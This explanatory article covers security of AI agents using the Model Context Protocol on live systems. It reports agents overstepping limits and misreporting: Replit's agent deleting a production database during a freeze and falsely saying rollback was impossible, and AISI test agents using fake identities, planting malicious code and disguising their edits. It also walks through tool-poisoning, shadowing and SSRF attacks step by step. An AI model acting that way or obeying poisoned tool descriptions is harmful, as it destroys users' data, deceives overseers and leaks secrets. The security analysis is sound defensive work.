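# Tool approval and security when personal AI agents act on live infrastructure

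## How does an agent connect to a tool server and get permission to use it?

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. Without tools, a model can only write. Granados (2026) describes users carrying out the model's suggested steps one at a time while it guesses at everything it cannot see. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which AI applications discover and call external tools, such as a database query or a function that files a ticket. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

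Use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has grown quickly. On the day the current version of the specification was released, 2026-07-28, which is also the version's name, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build MCP software (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the same post, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, said that agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries on its service. That is the vendor's own figure, but it is consistent with how many operators connect a personal agent to live systems and have it read dashboards, audit web pages and file tickets.

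The user normally approves a tool, or the whole server that offers it, only once, before the agent uses it on such a system. The tool's definition, its code and the data it returns can all change afterwards. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on what the approval covers and which limits still apply if the approval was a mistake.

### Who takes part in a tool call

The user's AI application contains a client, the part that communicates with tool servers and shows approval prompts. A tool server is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls. It can run as a subprocess on the user's computer or on someone else's machine, which the client reaches over HTTP. The tools act on a system behind the server, such as a monitoring database, and the server usually has its own credentials for that system. Kearns (2026) stresses in *MCP in production* that a tool server that other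 people depend on uses those credentials on behalf of many callers.

The model produces text that names a tool and supplies arguments, and the client turns that text into a request. The model itself has no connection to the tool server.

Take an operator who keeps a company's web shop running. She has connected her agent to three tool servers:

| Tool server | Who runs it | Tools | What it reaches |
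|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard server | Her own company | `query_metrics`, `edit_alert_rule` | The monitoring system, through a service account (a non-human account whose credentials the server uses) |
| Page-audit server | An outside company | `audit_page` | Any web page whose address the agent sends |
| Ticket server | Her own company | `read_ticket`, `create_ticket`, `add_comment` | The ticket queue, in which colleagues and customers write |

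One morning she asks the agent whether last night's checkout errors need a ticket.

### From the tool list to the result

All messages between client and server follow JSON-RPC 2.0, as the base specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires. This is a plain format in which one program sends a method name with parameters and the other returns a result or an error. The client sends each server a `tools/list` request, and each server returns its tool definitions. One of the two from the dashboard server might look like this:

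```json
{
  "name": "query_metrics",
  "description": "Return the values of a metric over recent hours.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "metric": { "type": "string" },
      "hours": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["metric", "hours"]
  }
}
```

*Tools*, a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, defines this format. The name identifies the tool, the description explains it in ordinary prose, and the input schema lists the arguments it accepts and their types. A server may add a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are optional hints about behaviour that clients must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The definitions of `edit_alert_rule` and `query_metrics` arrive in the same list and the same form. Apart from any hints, only their wording and parameters indicate that the first tool changes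 something and the second only reads.

The client passes the definitions to the model with the operator's question. According to Kearns, the model then picks a tool based on its name, description and schema. The specification's term for this is "model-controlled", meaning that the user makes a tool available and the model decides when to use it and with what arguments. The model can therefore call a tool that the task does not need. Kearns reports a case from GitHub, the code-hosting company, in which an automated workflow only had to scan local file changes. In a single run, the agent made 342 permitted but unnecessary calls to a repository-search tool, 58% of all its tool calls.

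In the operator's case, the model picks `query_metrics`, with the checkout error rate as the metric and 12 as the number of hours. The client puts the tool name and arguments into a `tools/call` request. If the client uses per-call confirmation, a separate prompt that shows each proposed action and its arguments before it runs, it has to show that prompt before sending the request. The dashboard server then checks the arguments, queries the monitoring system under its service account and returns a few lines of text with the error rates.

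The client passes that text to the model, which may then choose another tool. It might search the queue with `read_ticket`, find nothing about the errors and then call `create_ticket`. The operator's one question would then have led to three calls on two servers without further input from her. A failed call does not necessarily stop the sequence. When a tool reports an error in the arguments, such as a date in the past, the specification recommends that the client show the error to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again.

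A tool server can also pause a call to request input from the user. It returns an `input_required` result containing a question, and the client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) presented the release candidate in May, they used the example of a prompt that asks whether to delete three files. Supabase, a database company, plans to use the mechanism before queries that would delete data. Such a prompt guards against an agent's error if the server is trustworthy, but not against a malicious server, because whoever wrote the server also controls the question and when it appears.

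### The protocol handshake and its removal

People who discuss MCP security often say "after the handshake", which can refer to either of two unrelated events. One is the `initialize` exchange, a technical handshake that the protocol used between two programs. The other, the only one that involves permission, is the user's first approval, which the client records.

Up to the specification of 25 November 2025, a client first sent the server an `initialize` request that stated the protocol version and the client's capabilities and name. The server replied with its own details, and the client confirmed. Over HTTP, the server could also issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. This exchange did not record consent or include the tool definitions, which came through `tools/list`. It could include text for the model, however. According to an OpenAI changelog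 entry (2026), ChatGPT reads instructions that a server returns during initialization and uses them alongside the tool metadata.

Version 2026-07-28 has neither the exchange nor the session. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in the `_meta` field, where the client should also include its name. Servers must support a `server/discover` request, which a client can use to learn their capabilities in advance, but the client doesn't have to send it.

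The change was meant to make large tool servers easier to run. A session identifier tied the client to the machine that had issued it, so operators of large servers had to route each client back to the same machine or keep a shared store of sessions. GitHub (2026) reports that the change let it stop writing to a database at every `initialize` and reading from one at every call.

As a side effect, the removal leaves the new version of the protocol with no opening event to which a user's consent could be tied. Each `tools/call` request is self-contained and may reach a server machine that has never dealt with this client before. To tie an approval to a particular set of tools, the client has to store its own record of that set.

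Both versions are in use, and it is only partly known which clients have moved to the new one. Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published on release day, that it was rolling out support across Claude products, but gave no completion date. OpenAI added the new version to Codex, its coding agent, with release 0.147.0 in August 2026, but users have to switch it on. GitHub's tool server supported the new version before the official release and still works with older clients. The official SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported it from release day, and the Ruby SDK has since followed. Kearns warns against assuming that an SDK already in place uses the new version without an upgrade or an explicit setting. The operator's client may well send `initialize` to one of her three servers and not to the others.

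This mixed state will probably last a while. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) updated their roadmap in November, with 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version.

### What the specification promises about a tool list

When a client sends `tools/list`, a server that follows version 2026-07-28 must return the tools currently available to that client. The list may be empty and may change over time. It may also depend on the authorization sent with the request, so a server can list only the tools the caller has permission to use. The list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

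Under the provision on authorization, the tools a server lists can depend on the user's rights, so the list can change even if nobody touches the server's code. Suppose the operator starts with read-only rights on the dashboard server, and her list contains only `query_metrics`. If an administrator later widens her rights, `edit_alert_rule` appears in the list. A colleague who vetted the server from another account may also have seen a different list from hers.

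Under the specification, a server must not vary its tool list by connection, so two requests with the same credentials at the same moment should return the same tools. But a server that doesn't follow the specification could still return different ones.

Each list must also carry a freshness time in milliseconds, `ttlMs`, which is 300,000 (five minutes) in the specification's example. A companion field, `cacheScope`, controls whether shared intermediaries may store the list or only the client may. The changelog describes `ttlMs` as a "freshness hint", and it doesn't guarantee that the tools will stay the same for that long. If a server's owner changes a tool one second after the client fetches the list, the client may keep using its old copy for the rest of the five minutes. Servers can announce changes, but a client has to subscribe to the announcements. When the five minutes are up, the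 client can fetch the list again and get the current definitions, but the protocol doesn't require it to show them to the user.

Clients rely on stored tool lists. The Codex release that introduced the new version also shows the model cached tools before their server has started. The maintainers plan to add ETags, labels that web servers use to distinguish versions of a file, but the roadmap mentions them mainly for tool call results.

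### First approval

The protocol leaves it to client developers to decide how users consent to tool calls. The specification's page on tools states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". It recommends that a human always be in the loop and able to deny a call, and that applications show which tools the model can see, indicate when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts. It also recommends that clients show users the arguments before sending a call, to prevent accidental or deliberate data leaks.

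All of these use the word SHOULD, which in technical standards marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. A client that asks its user only once, or never, can therefore still conform to MCP. The specification uses MUST, which marks a requirement, for several of the server's duties, including validating inputs, controlling access and limiting the rate of calls.

Clients differ in how they handle approval. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex* describes an approval policy that governs when the agent must stop and ask, and a sandbox that limits what it can touch on the user's machine. Release 0.147.0 added a setting that lets an automatic reviewer handle approvals. A tool server cannot readily distinguish a person's approval from an automatic one, because the `tools/call` request has no standard field for a person's consent. The maintainers list "human-presence attestation",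 a way to distinguish a client with a person at it from an unattended agent, among the topics still under discussion.

Remote servers often require a separate form of consent, in which the user logs in through a browser and allows the client to access the server with certain rights. This determines which credentials the client may present, but not which tools the model may use or when. The maintainers concede in the roadmap that the design assumes a person with a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent. They also concede that many existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. In companies, the user may not have to authorize the server at all. An Anthropic feature lets an administrator authorize a server once for the whole organisation, and each employee finds it connected at first login.

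The first time the agent tries to use a tool, the operator's client asks her to approve it and saves her approval if she agrees. She approves all six tools in the first week, including `edit_alert_rule`, which she approves one afternoon to raise a single noisy threshold. From then on, the agent can change any alert rule that the dashboard server's service account can reach, without another prompt.

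## What can go wrong when an agent holds working credentials?

When the operator's agent calls `edit_alert_rule`, the monitoring system receives a request from the dashboard server's service account, checks that this account may edit alert rules, and changes the rule. It doesn't check the operator's saved approval, so a colleague, a script or an intruder could make the same change by sending the same request through the same server.

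### Whose authority a tool call uses

Every call to a tool server runs with the server's network access as well as its credentials. A server inside a company's network can often connect to databases and internal services that the operator's laptop cannot reach, and the agent can use that access through the server's tools.

The agent can therefore do everything its servers can do, separately or in combination. For example, the dashboard server can read internal sales and error figures, and the ticket server can write to customers. An agent with both can copy an internal figure into a comment that a customer reads, which neither server can do alone. The operator created that ability when she connected the second server, although neither server's owner granted it.

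How much a single tool server adds to an agent's access depends largely on the server's service account. Grafana Labs publishes a tool server for Grafana, its open-source program for displaying metrics and logs in dashboards and sending alerts. The documentation, *Grafana MCP server*, lists the permissions each tool needs, which an administrator can restrict to a single dashboard or data source. For people who value convenience over tight limits, it suggests giving the service account the built-in Editor role, which has broad read and write access. Anyone who does this just to ask questions about dashboards also gives the agent the right to change them. The server offers its main write tools unless whoever sets it up turns them off.

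A tool's name is a poor guide to what it can do with an agent's credentials. `grafana_api_request` calls Grafana's programming interface directly, so the permissions it needs depend on the request. `query_sql`, which is off by default, forwards any database command it receives, so it can delete a table if the credentials allow it. Grafana Labs also provides a setting that restricts which logs the log tools can read, but warns in *Command-line flags* that three other tools can bypass it: `grafana_api_request`, a tool that renders log panels as images, and an optional tool that passes questions to Grafana's AI assistant. An administrator has to disable all three for the restriction to hold.

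A shared service account also makes it harder to establish who did what. If twenty colleagues' agents use the dashboard server, the monitoring system's log attributes all their changes to one account. To identify its callers, the server has to authenticate them itself. It cannot forward each user's own token to the monitoring system, because the protocol forbids a tool server to accept tokens that were not issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this rule. The server may be unable to tell its clients apart, the system behind it may log the wrong source, and a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay.

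The same guidance describes how an attacker can misuse a person's earlier consent. Some tool servers act as a go-between for an outside service and identify themselves to it with the same client ID for every client. When a user first logs in, the outside service stores a cookie in her browser that records her consent for that ID. An attacker can then register a client with the go-between and send her a link. When she opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the login code goes to the attacker. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who has none. The attack works only if the go-between lets clients register themselves and doesn't ask for consent for each one. Version 2026-07-28 of the protocol deprecates this form of registration, but servers that still support it remain exposed.

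### Which actions the operator could take back

The operator approved six tools, but the accounts her servers use may have rights that no tool uses yet. Suppose the dashboard server's account can also edit dashboards and the ticket server's account can also close tickets. Either server's owner could then add a tool for that action without changing any credentials.

| Action | Tool | Who sees it | Can she undo it? |
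|---|---|---|---|
| Query a metric | `query_metrics` | The operator, and the company that runs the model if it runs elsewhere | There is no change to undo, but she cannot recall data that has left the company |
| Silence an alert | `edit_alert_rule`, by raising the threshold | Possibly nobody, since the only effect is a missing notification | She can restore the rule, but not the hours in which nobody responded |
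| Edit a dashboard | None yet | Everyone who opens it, though they may not notice the change | Yes, if the system keeps earlier versions, but not the decisions people based on it |
| Audit a page | `audit_page` | The outside company that runs the server, and the owner of the page | No, because both already have the address |
| Close a ticket | None yet | Whoever filed it and the team that handles it | She can reopen it, but not recall the email that announced the closure |
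| Post a public comment | `add_comment` | Customers and anyone else who follows the ticket | She can delete it, but not the copies people have received |

The usual division between read and write tools doesn't match the last column well. `audit_page` changes nothing, but any internal address or private link the agent sends to it is permanently disclosed to another company. Editing a dashboard is a write, but it is among the easier actions to reverse. Grafana, for instance, keeps saved versions of each dashboard with the author and time. According to its documentation, though, deleting an annotation (a note attached to a graph) is permanent.

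Reading data can also use a lot of resources. Grafana Labs warns that a log query with too broad a selection can scan terabytes of data. Its tool server can block such queries, with a default limit of 100 GiB per call, but only if someone enables the check.

The silenced alert probably deserves the most attention, because people rarely notice when an alert is missing. Grafana has a separate function for silences, which users can list and end. If an agent raises the alert's threshold instead, the rule looks ordinary except for an unusual number, which stays there until someone reads the rule. If the agent also closes the ticket about the underlying fault, the team has no alert or open ticket for it.

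### The Grafana MCP flaws

Everything so far assumes that calls come from the operator's client. Fogel (2026), in *Valid, But Never Issued*, describes how he and his colleagues at Pillar Security, a security company, found a flaw and a missing safeguard in Grafana Labs' tool server. They showed that people with no client and no approval could use the server's authority. Grafana Labs fixed the flaw and added the safeguard in August 2026. By then, the server had more than 1.9 million downloads on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software.

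Grafana Labs had already dealt with a related flaw in July. Its server accepted a request header (a line of metadata sent with a request) that specified which Grafana installation to contact, then sent its own service-account token to that address. An attacker who could reach the server could, without logging in, direct it to a machine they controlled and collect the token. Grafana Labs' advisory, *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026), classifies this as a confused-deputy flaw and rates it 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the common scale for the severity of software flaws. From version 0.17.1 on, the server no longer attached its token when the header named a different host, but it still connected to the address in the header.

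Pillar's researchers had earlier worked on a server for the database Dolt, which appeared to reject unauthenticated requests but still ran the tool calls in them. They then tested Grafana's server and found a similar weakness. Grafana's server used the session identifiers of the older protocol versions and checked only that an identifier had the right format, so a caller could make one up. The server then returned its tool list and ran tools for a caller who had presented no credential. In the researchers' test, a dummy Grafana installation recorded a request that carried the server's own token, which the caller had never held.

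The current version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions, but servers that need to remember earlier steps can issue a handle, such as a workflow number, which the caller sends back with its next request. A server could mistake possession of this handle for proof of the caller's identity, as could happen with sessions. The protocol's guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication and recommends that they tie each handle to the user who received it.

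The second finding concerned the header that the July fix had left in place. A caller could still choose where the server sent a request, along with the request's method, path, body and headers, and the server returned the response. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to machines the attacker couldn't otherwise reach. The researchers used it against an imitation of a cloud metadata service, an internal address where cloud machines can get temporary credentials, and retrieved the dummy credentials they had placed there.

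The flaw, CVE-2026-19516, has a CVSS score of 9.1. According to Grafana Labs' advisory, *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026), the attacker must be able to call the `grafana_api_request` tool, so the score is calculated for an attacker with low-level privileges. But if a server didn't authenticate its callers, anyone who could reach it could call the tool. Changing only the privileges field to "none" raises the score to 9.9.

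Pillar reported both problems on 2 August. Grafana accepted the reports on 10 August and released version 1.1.0 the same day. According to the release notes, Grafana Labs' *grafana/mcp-grafana v1.1.0*, the server dropped support for the header, which closed the SSRF flaw. Operators can also now set a token that HTTP callers must present, and the server then rejects requests without it before any tool runs. If nobody sets the token, the server still starts on an address that other machines can reach and only logs a security error.

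Upgrading fixed the second problem, but administrators also had to set the token to fix the first. SC Media's report that Grafana had patched both weaknesses is therefore true only for administrators who did both.

Grafana acknowledged that the server had shipped without caller authentication, but regarded the new token as a security improvement rather than a vulnerability fix. This view has some merit, because by default the program communicates with a client on the same machine through a local pipe. Strangers on the network cannot reach that pipe, so a caller token would add little. But the ready-made Docker image starts in a network mode and listens on all addresses, although the person running it still has to open the port. An administrator may also assume that the server authenticates callers because it rejects badly formed session identifiers.

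The label also has practical consequences. Fogel's timeline gives a CVE number only for the SSRF flaw. Many companies track vulnerabilities by these numbers, and an administrator who does so could install version 1.1.0, mark the issue as closed and still run a server that anyone on the network can use.

Grafana Labs says a future major release will not start in this unprotected state, but version 2.1.1, from October 2026, still does. The header is also back as an option, off by default, for companies that run many Grafana installations behind one tool server. Callers who use it must now supply their own Grafana token, and an administrator can list the permitted addresses. Grafana Labs warns that without such a list, a caller can use a fake token to make the server send requests to internal services.

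Pillar's researchers ran the demonstration against dummy systems and accessed no live Grafana installation or cloud metadata service. Fogel points out that not every deployment could reach such a service. The July fix prevented the server from sending its service-account token to the foreign destination. Neither Fogel nor Grafana Labs reports an attack on a real deployment. The tests show that the mechanism worked, but an intruder's gains would have depended on the service account's rights and the network around the server.

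Fogel describes a tool server as an "identity broker" because it turns a caller's instruction into an action under the server's identity. Neither fix can therefore replace the other. Authentication determines who may use the server, while limits on destinations determine where it may connect, so a caller with a valid token could still have exploited the SSRF flaw. The operator's approval would not have helped against either problem. If her company's dashboard server had been exposed this way, a stranger on the network could have called its tools without going through her agent.

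### A deleted production database

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using Replit, a coding platform where an AI agent writes and runs software. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his company's live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent had also disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

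The freeze and the directive were text that the model had received. The agent's database access still worked throughout, so no technical control stopped it from acting on a bad decision. Instructions can make an agent less likely to attempt an action, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on its credentials.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database, making a rollback to an earlier state impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his later post saying that the rollback had worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but both accounts agree that the data was recovered. Had Lemkin believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

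Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* recounts that when Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. These replies, which press reports emphasized, are weak evidence of what went wrong. A model produces an explanation of its actions in the same way as any other text, and this agent had just given a false answer about the rollback. An operator in Lemkin's position should check the database's logs and backups before acting on anything the agent says about the damage.

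The evidence for the case is mainly Lemkin's posts and screenshots and Masad's confirmation. The agent also ran on a model from mid-2025, and newer models may make such mistakes less often. That would make another deletion less likely, but it wouldn't reduce the damage if one happened.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production databases, improving its rollback function, and developing a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without touching live code. Masad wrote that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". That is plausible for an agent that develops software, since it can do most of its work on a copy. The operator's agent, however, has to tell her what is happening in the live web shop, and a copy of the monitoring system would be of little use for that.

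### Agents that exceeded their task

Replit's agent misused access that it already had. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed a case in which agents looked for means beyond those they already had. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the exercise and targeted real people and organisations.

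In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

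The attempts to plant malicious code failed, and AISI has found no evidence that they caused real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Its security team discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because general monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team stopped all runs within an hour of the alert.

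The test conditions differed from ordinary use in ways that made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The agents did not break out of the isolated test environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the intended scope. But AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. AISI cannot yet determine when the agents understood that their actions were real.

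Ten runs out of 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often personal agents misbehave. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and most of them were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no such action in their 44 combined runs. AISI cannot say how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and it sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

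The finding applies more to agents with broad access and a difficult task than to the operator's agent. Her question about checkout errors is much easier than a hacking exercise, and her model still has its safeguards. Her three servers also let the agent do far less than AISI's set-up did. `audit_page` can send an address to an outside company, but it cannot open an account or upload a file. If she later connects a web browser or a command line, the agent could do both, and the table of six actions would no longer cover everything it can do on her behalf.

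## What does the user see when approving a tool, and what does the model receive?

The operator approved three servers by connecting them. Her client then prompted her to approve each tool the first time the agent tried to use it. A stricter client would also have prompted her for every call. People call all of these decisions "approval", but connecting a server, allowing a tool and allowing a single call each authorize something different.

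### Approving a server, a tool or a single call

A user who approves a server lets her client connect to it and fetch its tool list. If the server runs on her computer, she also lets a new program start there. Microsoft warns in the documentation for its code editor, VS Code, that local tool servers can run arbitrary code on the user's machine. Such a program can read files or connect to the internet without waiting for a tool call, so prompts to approve tool calls don't prevent it from doing so.

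Approving a tool, as the operator did with `edit_alert_rule`, lets the model call it with any arguments for as long as the approval lasts. Approving a single call allows one action with the arguments shown in the approval prompt. If the operator's client had asked about each call, she could have checked the rule and the new value before each change.

A tool's definition can reach the model even if the operator never approves the tool, because a client normally sends the model the definitions of all connected tools. If the operator refuses to let the agent run `audit_page`, the client blocks the call, but the model has already received the description. Some clients may send less. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model a search function for tools by default, so a description that no search returns may never reach the model.

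### What clients ask and how long they remember

By default, VS Code prompts the user to confirm every action that their settings don't already allow. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the user can review the tool's name and arguments in the prompt. According to *Use tools with agents*, they have to expand the tool details to see the arguments. A user in a hurry can therefore approve a call without looking at them. The user can allow one use or choose a broader approval, and the options depend on the tool and the type of session.

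The user can trust all of a server's tools with one tick in a separate menu. VS Code keeps a list of saved approvals that she can change or clear. She can also set a tool to require her approval every time, with no option to save it, which would suit `edit_alert_rule`. Or she can turn off all confirmations, or have a second language model check each call so that she has to review only those it doesn't approve.

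VS Code can also prompt the user to approve a tool's result before adding it to the conversation. For `audit_page`, approving the call lets an address leave the company, while approving the result lets text from someone else's web page reach the model. According to VS Code's security guidance, results from a connected server aren't necessarily safe, so trusting the server isn't enough reason to approve them.

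Claude Code has a separate approval step for tool servers that come with a software project. A project can include a file that lists these servers, and anyone who copies the project gets the list. Claude Code marks each such server "Pending approval" and doesn't connect to it until the user reviews it. The project's author could try to bypass this step by including settings that approve the servers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores those settings until the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder.

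VS Code also applies its folder-wide trust setting to servers listed in a project. In either program, a user who accepts the trust dialog just to work on the code may also be deciding about tool servers she hasn't looked at.

By default, the client from GitLab, a code-hosting company, requires users to approve every tool by hand in each session. According to GitLab's help text, these approvals end when the user closes the editor or the workflow ends, while approvals in the configuration file persist. In that file, the user can approve individual tools by name or use a single setting to approve all of a server's "current and future tools".

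Not every client has offered an option between confirming every call and allowing a tool permanently. In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a post on the forum for the code editor Cursor, a user described having only those two choices and asked for approvals that end with the chat.

Under GitLab's default, the operator's approval of `edit_alert_rule` would have ended when she closed her editor that afternoon, but in her own client it is still valid. Approvals that expire sooner lead to more prompts, however, and people may get used to clicking through them.

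### How tool poisoning works

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool definition. The definition can be harmful from the start, so the user may approve it in that state. Invariant Labs, a company that works on agent security, disclosed the attack in April 2025. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrates it with a tool that adds two numbers:

1. The attacker offers a server with the addition tool. Its definition has an extra parameter for a text note, and its description instructs the model to copy private files from the user's computer into that note.
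2. The user connects the server. Her client shows her a simplified description and passes the full one to the model.
3. She asks for a sum. The model treats the hidden instruction as part of how the tool works and reads the files.
4. The client asks her to confirm a call to the addition tool, and she agrees.
5. The call carries the contents of the files to the attacker's server, which can still return the correct sum.

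The company's researchers tested this on Cursor. The agent read a private key for logging in to other machines and a settings file that typically contains credentials for other tool servers, then sent both to the malicious server. Cursor showed a confirmation prompt, but even the expanded view hid the full arguments, so the user didn't have the information she needed to recognize the theft.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about where the email tool had to send messages. When the user asked the agent to write to a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing. It works even if the agent never calls the addition tool. The trusted server received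 a correctly formed request for a legitimate tool, and only the recipient was wrong.

The same thing could happen with the operator's three servers. The outside company behind the page-audit server could put a false rule about customer comments into the description of `audit_page`. The agent might then fetch internal sales figures with `query_metrics` and publish them with `add_comment`. The operator has approved both of these tools, which belong to her own company. The page-audit server's log would contain no call, and refusing to approve `audit_page` wouldn't have prevented the leak.

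Clients could make the attack easier to notice by displaying full descriptions and full arguments. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes another Invariant Labs demonstration, in which the stolen text was outside the visible part of the confirmation prompt. Willison urges developers to treat the specification's recommendations on human oversight as requirements. But displaying a description is not always enough. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) found that the approval view can differ from what the model receives.

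### How often models follow poisoned definitions

Invariant Labs' experiments showed that the attack was possible, and *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it succeeded. Its 1,348 test cases were built around 353 real tools from 45 live servers. In each case, the model received a server's real tools and one poisoned tool, followed by a harmless request such as creating a file. The researchers recorded which tools the model chose and with what arguments.

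MCPTox counts an attack as successful only if the model chooses a legitimate tool for the harmful action. A call to the poisoned tool counts as a failure because an unfamiliar tool is easier to notice. MCPTox therefore measures the kind of influence that Invariant Labs found in its email experiment.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely recognized the danger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the hidden instruction.

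Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user had asked for succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for the two kinds of attack that led the model to make a different call. This is a problem for confirmation prompts, because an operator who asked for a comment and sees `add_comment` in the prompt has little reason to examine the arguments closely.

These figures describe the models of 2025. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, including several newer ones. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and directly through OpenAI's programming interface. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the agents' tool calls run. They planted a secret in a file and set up a server to record any requests it received.

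The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict, but the rate varied widely between models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

An attack could count as successful without stealing the secret. The secret reached the recording server in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, or about 2.8% of all runs with a verdict. In another 487, the server received a request without the secret. In nearly all the others, the agent had made a suspicious call or read the planted file, but the server received nothing. Most of those calls went to dummy tools that couldn't send anything, but an attacker's real tool might have. The rate of theft under these conditions is therefore probably between 2.8% and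 22.9%.

The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% is not reliable evidence of a year's progress. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies. Its rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later test. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but differences between the tests could account for much of the gap.

Comparisons within the later study are more reliable. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all stayed below 2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 reached 12.5% and 14.5%. The rate doubled from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Wang and colleagues had concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, but the Anthropic results show that this isn't a general rule.

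Low rates also call for caution. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques, so a model may have done well partly because its training included similar attacks. Recognizing an attack doesn't always prevent it, either. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for only 10 attacks, but in four of them it identified the prompt injection in writing before making the harmful call.

Two other tests from 2026 show how much the choice of attack matters. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MCPSECBENCH* that tool poisoning succeeded in all 15 attempts on each of three platforms, including Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5. They tried far fewer variations than Shaikh and Montaruli, so their result shows that an attack can work reliably, but not that most attacks do. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers a browser variant of the protocol. One set of misleading descriptions succeeded in 78%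 of cases with GPT-5.4 and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6, while another succeeded in 35% and 0%, respectively.

The frameworks add little protection. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected their code and found none that checks descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The researchers reported five problems to four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain, which publishes one of the frameworks, replied that its library is supposed to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset replied that their software treats a connected tool server as trusted.

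That division of labour is defensible if someone else has checked the server. In practice, it often leaves the check to the user who approved the connection, and she may never have seen the full descriptions. If she misses something harmful, protection depends largely on whether the model resists it.

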